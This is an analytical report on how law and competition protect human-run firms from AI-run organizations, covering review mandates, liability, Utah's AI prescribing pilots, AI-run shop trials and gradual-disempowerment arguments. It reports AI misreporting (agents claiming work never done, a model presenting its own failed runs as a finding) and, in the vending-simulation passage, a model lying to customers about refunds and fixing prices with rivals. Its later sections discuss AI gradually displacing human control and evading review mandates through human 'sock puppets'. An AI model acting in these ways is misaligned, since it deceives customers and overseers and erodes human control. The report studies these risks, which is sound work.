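Company law blocks firms with no humans more effectively than it blocks AI-run firms. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts as they cooperate and compete with others. An AI system cannot be a Delaware director, but an AI-run company can have a human owner and a human board. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has even argued that American law would let someone set up a limited liability company, which needs no board, put software in control of it, and then leave. Few lawyers would want to rely on this argument in court, and most AI-run firms would not need it.

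### How carefully people check

A requirement for human approval preserves much less human work if the person approves almost everything at a glance. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine tests and treatments that patients had already received. At $150 an hour, putting a doctor's name on a decision costs $25 if the review takes ten minutes and 5 cents if it takes 1.2 seconds.

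People also defer to software when they take their time. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment used a few dozen scans and put no patients at risk, so radiologists may be more careful at work, but they may also be more rushed.

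Human review can also fail when people overrule good advice. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Requiring human review can therefore add cost without improving accuracy, especially where the software is better than the reviewer.

A law's wording affects how easily a firm can reduce human review to a formality. PYMNTS reports that many state bills require human sign-off without specifying how thorough the review must be. An Oklahoma bill would require qualified people to review each decision but not to exercise independent judgement, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*. Utah's new insurance law does require independent medical judgement. Alabama and Georgia forbid insurers to base coverage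 decisions solely on AI, but a quick human glance might satisfy that rule. The American Medical Association quotes a stricter Texas law, which bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly".

Even a strictly worded law is hard to enforce, because an inspector can see who signed a decision but not how carefully they considered it. Regulators could instead check how long reviewers spend, or add known mistakes to the cases they review and count how many they catch.

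### Liability can favour either side

A firm usually cannot avoid liability by saying that its software made the decision. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Whether liability holds AI-run firms back depends on how often their systems cause harm and whether the firms can buy insurance. Suppose a mistake costs a clinic $1 million in damages, a doctor makes one in every 10,000 cases, and an AI system makes one in every 20,000. The expected damages are $100 per case for the doctor and $50 for the AI system, so the AI-run clinic has the advantage on liability.

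An insurer may charge the AI-run clinic more because a faulty software update could harm thousands of patients in a week, whereas doctors mostly make their mistakes separately. If the insurer adds $60 per case for this risk, the clinic pays $110 and loses its advantage. Some insurers would rather not cover the risk at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

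This disadvantage may shrink as evidence accumulates. A firm with records of a million decisions can show an insurer how often its system fails, which a clinic with three doctors cannot do. Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, has already obtained malpractice insurance for the system. Detailed records can also help patients prove that a firm was at fault, so they favour firms whose systems are safe. Large human-run firms can keep good records too, so liability may favour large firms more than it favours either human or AI management.

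Firms with few assets can escape part of the cost of liability. If the AI-run clinic has only $200,000 and no insurance, it can lose no more than that on a claim, so its expected cost per case is $10 instead of $50. It could then undercut safer rivals. Compulsory insurance would close this gap and also give insurers a good deal of influence over which AI-run firms can open.

### Cost and safety

The case against these rules is that customers pay more for work that someone or something else could do as well. Evidence from human workers supports this in some cases. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) compared American states that let nurse practitioners work independently with states that required a doctor's involvement. The stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%, with no sign of lower infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

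AI could make the savings larger. Doctronic charges $4 to renew a prescription, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says that 125,000 Americans die preventable deaths each year because patients don't take their medicine as prescribed, and he attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. These figures are weak evidence for the product because they come from the company, but some patients do run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

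The safety case is strongest where customers cannot judge the work and mistakes are hard to reverse. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that maternal deaths fell by roughly 7% where American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. The sponsors of California's insurance law made a similar argument about automated denials, and Senator Becker's office warned that such denials could lead to serious illness or death. An insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses treatment, so it has less reason than a therapist or pilot to correct the error.

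The evidence on train crew size is thin on both sides. Regulators took up the issue after a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster. The train drivers' union BLET stresses that a second person can catch errors, respond to emergencies and take over if the driver falls ill. But in 2019 the American regulator dropped an earlier version of the rule because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, argues that the data still do not show this, and Rinehart notes that European countries have moved to one-person crews.

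A court can uphold a mandate without proof that it is worth its cost. The railways argued that the regulator had ignored the cost of the extra workers its crew-size rule required. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court rejected this argument partly because the regulator might still let some railways use one-person crews.

### How long the rules last

Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology improved, and a federal rule now protects the remaining two jobs. The Biden administration wrote the rule, and the Trump administration later defended it in court. The rule has the kind of support that Meyer and Zucker describe, since workers stood to lose their jobs while the savings from smaller crews would be spread thinly over everyone who buys goods that travel by rail. Of about 13,500 public comments on the proposal, more than 98.5%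 were in favour.

Taxi licensing collapsed much faster. New York had limited the number of cabs since 1937 by requiring each to have a medallion, a permit that owners could sell. In 2014 there were still fewer than 14,000 medallions, and some had sold for over $1 million. Uber had arrived in 2011 with cars that customers booked through a phone app. These cars came under a different licence, with no limit on numbers. By 2018 tens of thousands of them were working in the city, and medallions were selling for under $200,000. The city capped the new cars that year, too late to restore the medallions' value.

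Uber was more efficient than taxis and also benefited from a gap in the law. Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger (2016) found that, on average across the American cities they studied, the share of working time drivers spent with a passenger was about 30% higher for Uber than for taxis. San Francisco and California officials ordered the company to stop in 2010, but it gained customers so quickly that in 2013 California created a new legal category for ride-hailing instead. Governments that acted sooner had more success. Denmark passed a law in 2017 that required taximeters and seat sensors, and Uber left the country. It returned years later by working with licensed taxi firms.

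New York required Uber's drivers to hold a licence from the city's taxi regulator, which preserved the need for human drivers, but medallion owners still lost most of their investment. Human drivers' role is now less secure, because several states let Waymo carry paying passengers in cars with no driver.

A company offering an AI doctor would find it harder than Uber did to start without permission, because pharmacies have to accept its prescriptions. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* points out that pharmacies outside Utah may not know whether a prescription from an AI system is valid. Companies have therefore asked governments to suspend the rules.

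Utah has a programme that waives state laws for AI companies for one to three years. In January 2026 the programme let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can act alone, and about 10% afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months, when doctors were still checking every case. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these agreed 91% of the time. A second doctor agreed with the system in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. When the system referred a patient to a doctor instead of renewing, the doctor thought it too cautious 31% of the time.

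These results are encouraging for simple renewals, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect test when the doctors disagree with one another. A better test would track patients' outcomes.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the project from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Eleven of its members asked the state to halt it. The state continued the project and set up a joint working group with the board. A profession evidently has less power over its own licences when another office can waive them.

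In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne creams, from $4.99 a month. Doctors must approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes alone for up to 500 patients while doctors check every case afterwards, and eventually they check only a sample. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious harm to patients and written approval from the state to move from one stage to the next. The permission ends on 5 October 2027.

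A state cannot waive federal law, and the legal scholar Sara Gerke said in *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) that Utah's AI prescribing system may count as a medical device that needs federal approval. But the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's prescription renewal project, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services.

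New mandates are appearing at the same time. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). Utah tightened its rules on insurance denials in the same year it relaxed those on prescriptions. Its lawmakers seem more willing to let AI give patients something than to let it refuse them. Therapy does not fit this pattern, because seven states now restrict AI therapists even though they also offer help.

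## What AI-run organizations have shown so far

Legal barriers to AI-run organizations matter only if those organizations could otherwise outcompete human-run ones. As of late 2026, very few organizations are run by AI, and no public trial has shown one doing the same work as a human-run competitor at lower cost.

### Firms that use AI, tiny firms and AI-run firms

Human-run firms that use AI are common. About 18% of American firms, or roughly a million businesses, used it around the start of 2026, according to a Census Bureau survey.

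Firms with very few staff are also common, and they existed long before modern AI. About 30 million American businesses have no employees at all, and Instagram had 13 when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. AI seems to make such firms easier to build. In 2025 the programmer Maor Shlomo sold Base44, a company whose software builds apps from written descriptions, for about $80 million. It was six months old and had eight employees, but Shlomo ran it himself. There are probably dozens of well-documented firms of this kind, though it is hard to tell how many are small because of AI and how many because they pay contractors.

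The credible examples of AI-run businesses are about a dozen shops and vending machines, nearly all set up by one company, Andon Labs. Some other businesses described as AI-run turn out to be run by humans. For example, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up in 2025 in which all his colleagues were AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). They reported work that nobody had done, and mostly sat idle until he gave them instructions.

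### Anthropic's office shop

The best-documented trial is *Project Vend* (2025), which began with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because Anthropic's staff talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

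Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports better results in the next phase. Anthropic switched to newer models and gave them better software, including a record of what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

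Adding an AI manager helped much less. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. An owner can copy a good AI manager at little cost, but copies are poor at catching one another's mistakes.

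People still had to approve purchases, fill the shelves and rescue the shop from bad deals. The agents nearly agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and the reporters talked it into giving away its inventory.

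The shop's profits are hard to compare with an ordinary shop's. It had rent-free space and an office full of curious customers, and Anthropic did not report what the models or the human helpers cost. Sales were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) put total sales from its seven vending machines at just over $14,000, or about $2,000 each.

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The best model in November 2025 finished with about $5,500 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

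Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, lied to customers about refunds and, in a version of the test with competing machines, agreed on prices with its rivals. The office shop, by contrast, lost money because its agent was too eager to please. Owners may therefore find it hard to make an agent tougher without making it dishonest.

### A store and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop, with $100,000 and a three-year lease. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

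The founders were right. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an SFGate report that by September only $60,000 was left and sales were far below the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. If the store keeps losing $8,000 a month, its money will run out in the spring of 2027, about two years before the lease ends. The monthly loss may be lower, since part of the $40,000 already spent presumably went on opening the shop.

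SFGate's reporter was the only customer when he arrived at the store. He had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone, although a clerk at the counter could have sold it to him faster. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked for someone to pick it up. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

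People were still closely involved in the store's first dismissal. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the store's AI manager, had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna eventually recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The store is barely AI-run if people check most of its important decisions.

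Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened the same month, with a budget of $21,000 and an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. In these businesses, a lead agent acts as chief executive and other agents handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries (Fortune, 2026). The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers.

Mona was good at setting up the café but bad at running it day to day. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it failed to order bread in time, so the baristas had to stop selling sandwiches. In about a month, the café made $5,700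 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its budget.

An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once old orders fell outside the window, Mona lost track of them. Better records would probably fix much of this, as they did in Anthropic's shop.

An AI-run café in Stockholm made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and on many days its tokens cost at least as much as it earned (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). Free AI would not fix this shortage of customers. If customers spend $10 each on average, nine of them bring in $90, which would not pay one barista for a full day. Foster and colleagues found that demand mattered more than efficiency for the survival of American factories, and the same seems true of this café.

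The café's losses are weak evidence that AI manages badly, because human-run cafés also fail for lack of customers and there is no similar café with a human manager to compare it with. Its survival is no better as evidence that AI manages well. Andon Labs runs its shops as experiments and can keep an unprofitable one open to learn from it, so the shops have a soft budget constraint.

More cases may follow soon, because in September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, software that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents with access to email, phone and banking. Pion is still an early version with a waiting list. Businesses whose owners need the income would be a better test than experiments by researchers who can afford to lose money.

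### How good the newest models are at real work

Tests on office work show more clearly what AI can do, because they compare it with a human standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that employees of the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

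The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had to drop the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

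In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two newest leading models. None met the standard for an employee. Epoch is a single employer with demanding work, so other offices may already be able to hand more work to AI.

The work AI saves depends on how long its output takes to check and repair, so a score of 65% does not mean that it saves 65% of the work. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If an AI draft takes three hours to check and repair, the firm saves 70% of the employee's time, but it saves only 20% if the mistakes are hard to find and checking takes eight hours.

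AI that is good but unreliable may help human-run firms more than AI-run ones, because a human-run firm already has someone who can check the AI's work. An AI-run firm has to hire someone to do that, rely on another AI system or accept the mistakes. That would change for any task where the models become reliable enough to work unchecked, as they nearly are for Epoch's charts.

### Why cheaper AI does not make a firm equally cheap

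AI is getting cheaper very quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The investor Tunguz (2026) gives a similar general figure in *The AI Colander*, roughly tenfold a year.

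A firm's total costs fall much less, because AI replaces only some of them. Let m be the share of a firm's costs that pays for the people AI replaces, and q the cost of the AI as a fraction of what those people cost. If output and quality stay the same,

fall in total cost = m × (1 − q)

Suppose a café spends 10% of its budget on management, and AI can do that work for a fifth of the price (q = 0.2). Total costs fall by 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. If the AI then becomes 13 times cheaper, q drops to about 0.015, but the total saving rises only to 9.8% because the café still has to pay for coffee, rent and baristas. A translation agency that spends 60% of its budget on work AI can do would save 48% at first and 59% after the price fall.

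Even these figures overstate the advantage of being AI-run, because a human-run rival can buy the same AI. If both agencies use AI to translate, and managers make up 10% of the human-run agency's remaining costs, the AI-run agency can be at most 10% cheaper.

Firms may also spend more on AI as it improves. The 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of performance, but a shop that wants fewer mistakes may switch to a newer model or have the model check its work more often. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. They expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy, and designed their test around fields such as software, chip design, finance and law, where they think the best models are most valuable. An AI-run firm would probably gain its largest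 cost advantage in these fields, which need little physical labour, but most public trials have been of shops.

### Whether firms that adopt AI pull ahead

Almost all firms that use AI are still run by humans, so their results show the effects of AI tools rather than AI management. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Use was much more common among large firms (55%) than small ones (17%).

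Most firms had noticed little benefit from AI by early 2026. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Some firms may have been using AI only lightly, since the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

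Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in data on more than 12,000 European firms. Adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4% on average, with no sign of job losses, and the gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms. Firms that are already productive are more likely to adopt AI, which can make it look more useful than it is. The researchers tried to correct for this by using adoption rates among similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI.

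A 4% lead is small compared with the usual gaps between producers, which are around 50% even after correcting for errors. Cooper and colleagues' estimate for American factories in the 2000s implies that a firm 4% less profitable than another is only about a quarter of a percentage point more likely to close each year. The comparison is rough because output per worker is not the same as profitability. The data also mostly predate the models of 2026, so the current lead may be larger.

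Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) studied American factories using census data for 2017 and 2021, and found that AI reduced productivity and profits in the short run, especially at older businesses. Factories that adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others. But that comparison covers only factories that survived, so it cannot show whether adopting AI affected a factory's chance of closing.

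## Whether these protections would hold against AI-run organizations

Today's AI-run shops would lose to almost any competent shopkeeper. The argument that AI-run organizations will displace human-run ones concerns later systems, and it runs as follows:

1. AI-run organizations will come to do much of the economy's work better or more cheaply than human-run ones.
2. Customers and investors will move to them.
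3. No protection will hold widely for long.
4. People will therefore run little of the economy, even if nobody, human or AI, aims at that.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition will push decision-makers throughout society to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will "eventually be displaced by those who do not". It gives several reasons why firms would face this pressure. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power, whereas an expert takes years to train. Employers have to pay social security contributions and minimum wages for people, but nothing comparable for AI. Firms that expect AI to take over an occupation also stop training people for it, which makes human workers less competitive before AI can fully replace them.

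*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) told an earlier version as a set of stories. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another they start with their engineers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with their fast new customers. All three end with automated companies that trade mainly with one another and no longer need people. Critch compares this process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, persuading a single company to keep its human managers would change little.

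Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, likewise expected companies and countries that resist automation to lose to their competitors. He added that selection would favour selfish AI systems, and Critch's stories end in human extinction. The argument that AI-run organizations would displace human-run ones does not depend on AI being selfish or on humans going extinct.

None of these works estimates how strong selection is, so "eventually" could mean ten years or two hundred. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. That assumption has held up well so far, and the lack of an estimate of selection strength is a bigger problem.

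### The weak-selection objection

Badly run factories still exist after more than a century of competition. Most weak plants survive any given year, well-managed firms grow only a little faster than poorly managed ones, and government agencies seldom seem to close for inefficiency. If AI management gives firms an advantage similar to the one well-managed firms have now, human-run firms should last for generations.

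Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gave a more theoretical reason to doubt that competition shapes companies much. He started from Price's equation, which biologists use to calculate how fast a trait spreads:

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative reproductive success

The same equation works for market share if growth replaces reproduction. Suppose AI-run firms have half of a market and grow 2% a year faster than human-run ones. The covariance is about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, so their share rises by half a percentage point in a year. If they have 1% of the market, their share rises by about 0.02 percentage points.

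Small gains like these add up only if offspring resemble their parents over many generations. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and DNA is copied accurately enough for that. A company's character depends heavily on its leaders, who cannot divide themselves among its spin-offs. Bankruptcy removes some incompetent companies, but Yudkowsky thought human design explained far more about how the survivors work.

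AI weakens this part of the objection because developers can copy software exactly. Hendrycks also expects many generations of AI systems to pass within one human lifetime. In any case, displacement does not require competition to build anything complicated. A reader replied to Yudkowsky that a single round of selection can have dramatic results if the winning type already exists and multiplies quickly. For example, if AI-run firms start with 1% of a market, they would take about 71 years to reach 90% if the ratio of their market share to that of human-run firms grew by 10% a year, and about ten years if it doubled annually.

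But copying a firm's software does not copy its customers, premises or permits. Copying can also make rivals more alike. If human-run firms buy the same AI and do nearly as well with it, Price's equation predicts little change in market share, because selection acts on differences in success and these would be small.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect slow change for a different reason. In their view, AI will affect the economy gradually even if its capabilities advance rapidly, because better models do not remove the obstacles to using them. Developers have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to change. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the consequences of not modernizing it are now obvious.

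This argument is persuasive about existing organizations, but a new AI-run firm has no old procedures to change, just as the owners of steel minimills had no blast furnaces to convert. Air traffic control can stay old-fashioned partly because nobody can open a rival service. Slow changes can also become large, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what will follow the advanced but still gradual stage they describe. Their argument therefore counts against rapid displacement more than against displacement over several decades.

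### What a tenfold cost advantage would do

All the evidence for weak selection comes from firms whose costs differ by a factor of about two. If AI-run firms had a much larger cost advantage, the outcome would depend on how readily customers switch. If s is again the elasticity of substitution, a firm with a tenth of its rival's costs earns 10^(s − 1) times the rival's revenue, which is 1,000 times when s is 4 but only about 3 times when s is 1.5.

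Suppose an AI-run firm and a human-run firm have combined revenue of $8 million, and the human-run firm has fixed costs of $500,000 a year. If customers switch easily (s = 4), the human-run firm gets about $8,000 of the revenue and closes. If they switch less easily (s = 1.5), it gets $1.9 million and makes a profit of about $780,000.

Human-run firms' share of revenue also depends on the number of rivals. When s is 1.5, their share is 24% if there are as many such AI-run firms as human-run ones, and 3% if there are ten times as many. Owners who can copy a good AI manager cheaply have more reason to open those extra firms.

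A tenfold cost gap would be hard to reach, though. AI can cut a firm's costs by 90% only if at least 90% of those costs go to people it replaces, which rules out cafés and steelworks. A human-run firm can also buy the same AI. If management then makes up 10% of the human-run firm's costs, as in the translation example, an AI-run rival earns at most about 1.4 times as much revenue when s is 4.

For two firms with the same AI to differ tenfold, relying on human decisions would by itself have to put a firm at a very large disadvantage. This could happen in a business where a firm loses most of its deals while it waits for a person to approve them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that financial markets could become too fast for people to take part. In businesses such as hairdressing and roofing, few customers need that speed.

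### How each protection might fail

A protection can keep an organization open, keep people in its jobs, or keep people in control of it. Most of the protections that human-run firms have today only keep the firms open.

| Protection | Who pays | What could break it | What it guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who do not switch | Customers, through higher prices | AI that searches and switches for them; a very large price gap | The organization |
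| Limits on how far good firms can grow | Customers of the weaker firms | Good managers that owners can copy | The organization |
| Members who keep a failing body alive | Workers, through lower pay; funders | Their money runs out | The organization and its jobs |
| Rescues | Taxpayers and lenders | Rivals that can take over the failing firm's work at once | The organization |
| Favourable policy | Taxpayers and more efficient rivals | Tight budgets; lobbying by AI-run firms | The organization |
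| Acceptance of low returns | The producers | Living costs above their income; better work elsewhere | The human role, and control in a family business |
| Human-decision mandates | Customers | Waivers, careless approval, relocation | The human role, and control if reviewers can refuse |

AI may weaken customers' loyalty by finding cheaper suppliers and handling the paperwork of a switch. An AI-run firm can also buy a human-run firm that already has loyal customers, as cement companies bought concrete plants, instead of winning those customers one at a time. The customers' loyalty then raises the firm's sale price but does not help keep people in charge.

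The limit on how far good firms can grow looks more fragile, because it depends on scarce managers. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model an economy in which human and AI workers form firms. They distinguish workers' skill at tasks from their ability to coordinate. In their numerical example, output per worker is highest when a firm has

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

workers, where c is a score for coordination. People with a score of 0.75 work best in firms of six. A score of 0.95 raises the best size to 34, and 0.99 raises it to 174. Above 1, a larger firm always makes more per worker, and one AI firm can supply an entire large market. Higher skill at tasks raises output but leaves the best size unchanged.

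AI agents are still poor at coordinating. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed on 41–87% of tasks. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who in September 2026 attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. The protection therefore still holds to some extent, though how long it lasts may depend largely on how quickly coordination improves.

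People could keep working for surprisingly long if they accept low returns. In one version of the example, AI surpasses every person at both of the economy's tasks. Human specialists keep working even though their wage falls from 4.15 to 0.39, because they could get only 0.25 outside these firms. The handloom weavers also lasted because they had no better alternative. In another version, the specialists could get 1 outside these firms, which is also the cost of running one copy of the AI. As the AI's coordination improves past about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper, human-only firms vanish, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

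The sudden collapse comes from a model with free entry, no loyal customers and no government intervention. Imas and colleagues present their results as scenarios, not forecasts, but the results show how a long period in which human-run firms survive could end quickly, with little warning in the closure rate.

AI could also raise or lower the minimum income that people need to live on. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI-run firms will bid up the price of land and energy. Cheaper goods would lower that minimum, but a family that spends most of its income on rent gains little from cheap software.

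Rescues and subsidies last as long as someone is willing and able to pay for them. Rath's workers could pay for about five years. A government with growing tax revenue from AI could afford to support human-run firms for much longer, but it may have less reason to. Governments usually justify a rescue by the damage a closure would do, and that damage is small if an AI-run rival can serve the customers the next day. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of the money influencing governments and public opinion.

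Mandates are the protection that most directly requires people. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects them to be costly and hard to enforce. An AI system could pay a person to act as its "sock puppet", and a reviewer who argues with the AI or slows it down may lose the job. This objection is convincing for paperwork, where an inspector sees only a signature, but less so for a train crew, since anyone can check whether two people are in the cab. Unfortunately, the easiest rules to enforce are those that require a person to be present, and they do less to protect that person's judgement.

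### Survival without human control

An organization can outlast its human management by handing its decisions to AI. A family-owned clinic might keep its name, building and licensed therapists while software sets its prices, chooses its suppliers and decides whom to hire. Statistics on closures would not record the change.

Competition often changes firms without closing them, which is a serious problem for the weak-selection objection because most of the evidence for it concerns closure and growth. Nearly all of Minnesota's iron mines survived Brazilian competition by giving up old work rules, and the concrete plants that faced more rivals mostly improved instead of shutting. If the most profitable reform is to give up human management, similar pressure could leave many old organizations open but few of them run by humans. Imas and colleagues' model includes a case like this, in which a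 mixed firm gradually replaces its human specialists as AI improves, until only AI is left.

However, someone has to agree to the change, and managers rarely choose to eliminate their own jobs. Meyer and Zucker's theory implies that they would resist, and many of the Indian mill owners would not trust even human outsiders with senior posts. Owner-managed firms may therefore convert more slowly than companies whose shareholders can replace the chief executive. But Hendrycks describes how the change could happen gradually, with no single decision. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, go months without finding a mistake, and then stop checking to save time.

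The same protections would shelter AI-run organizations. An AI-run firm can have loyal customers, powerful creditors, a licence that keeps out newcomers and a government that fears its collapse. Selection might then be too weak to remove it, even if it served people badly or cost more than a human-run rival. In Critch's stories, by the time people realize that the automated companies no longer serve their interests, they depend on those companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down.

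Finally, human-run organizations could all survive and still become unimportant. Suppose they begin with 99% of an economy and grow by 2% a year, while the AI-run part doubles every two years. After about 21 years, the human-run part is 50% larger than it was, but its share of the economy has fallen to 10%. This could happen without anyone in it losing a job or taking a pay cut. Kulveit and colleagues call a milder version of this outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but have less and less say over the economy. The premise that customers and investors move to AI-run firms could therefore be largely true of new spending even if few existing customers left human-run ones.

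### Human owners, loyal customers and slow tasks

One reply is that people would still own the AI-run firms. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks why the future should not be fairly decentralized, with many checks and balances and "plenty of human ownership to boot". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if human labour loses its value, the minority who own capital will earn a large income from it.

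Ownership protects owners' income better than it protects their control. Mowshowitz replies to Cowen that competing owners will have to put AI in charge, because those who insist on making decisions themselves will lose to those who don't. His argument overstates the pressure on an owner content with modest profits, but it fits an investor in a competitive market. Owners may also fail to share in the new wealth. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the fortunes that followed. Kings likewise kept their thrones but became figureheads.

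Some customers would pay more for a human-run service. If enough of them would pay double, a human-run firm could survive with twice its rival's costs, though probably not with ten times. But customers mostly see the people who serve them. A diner who values a human waiter may not know or care whether an AI chose the menu, the suppliers and the waiter's hours, so this preference would protect jobs like the waiter's more than it would protect human management.

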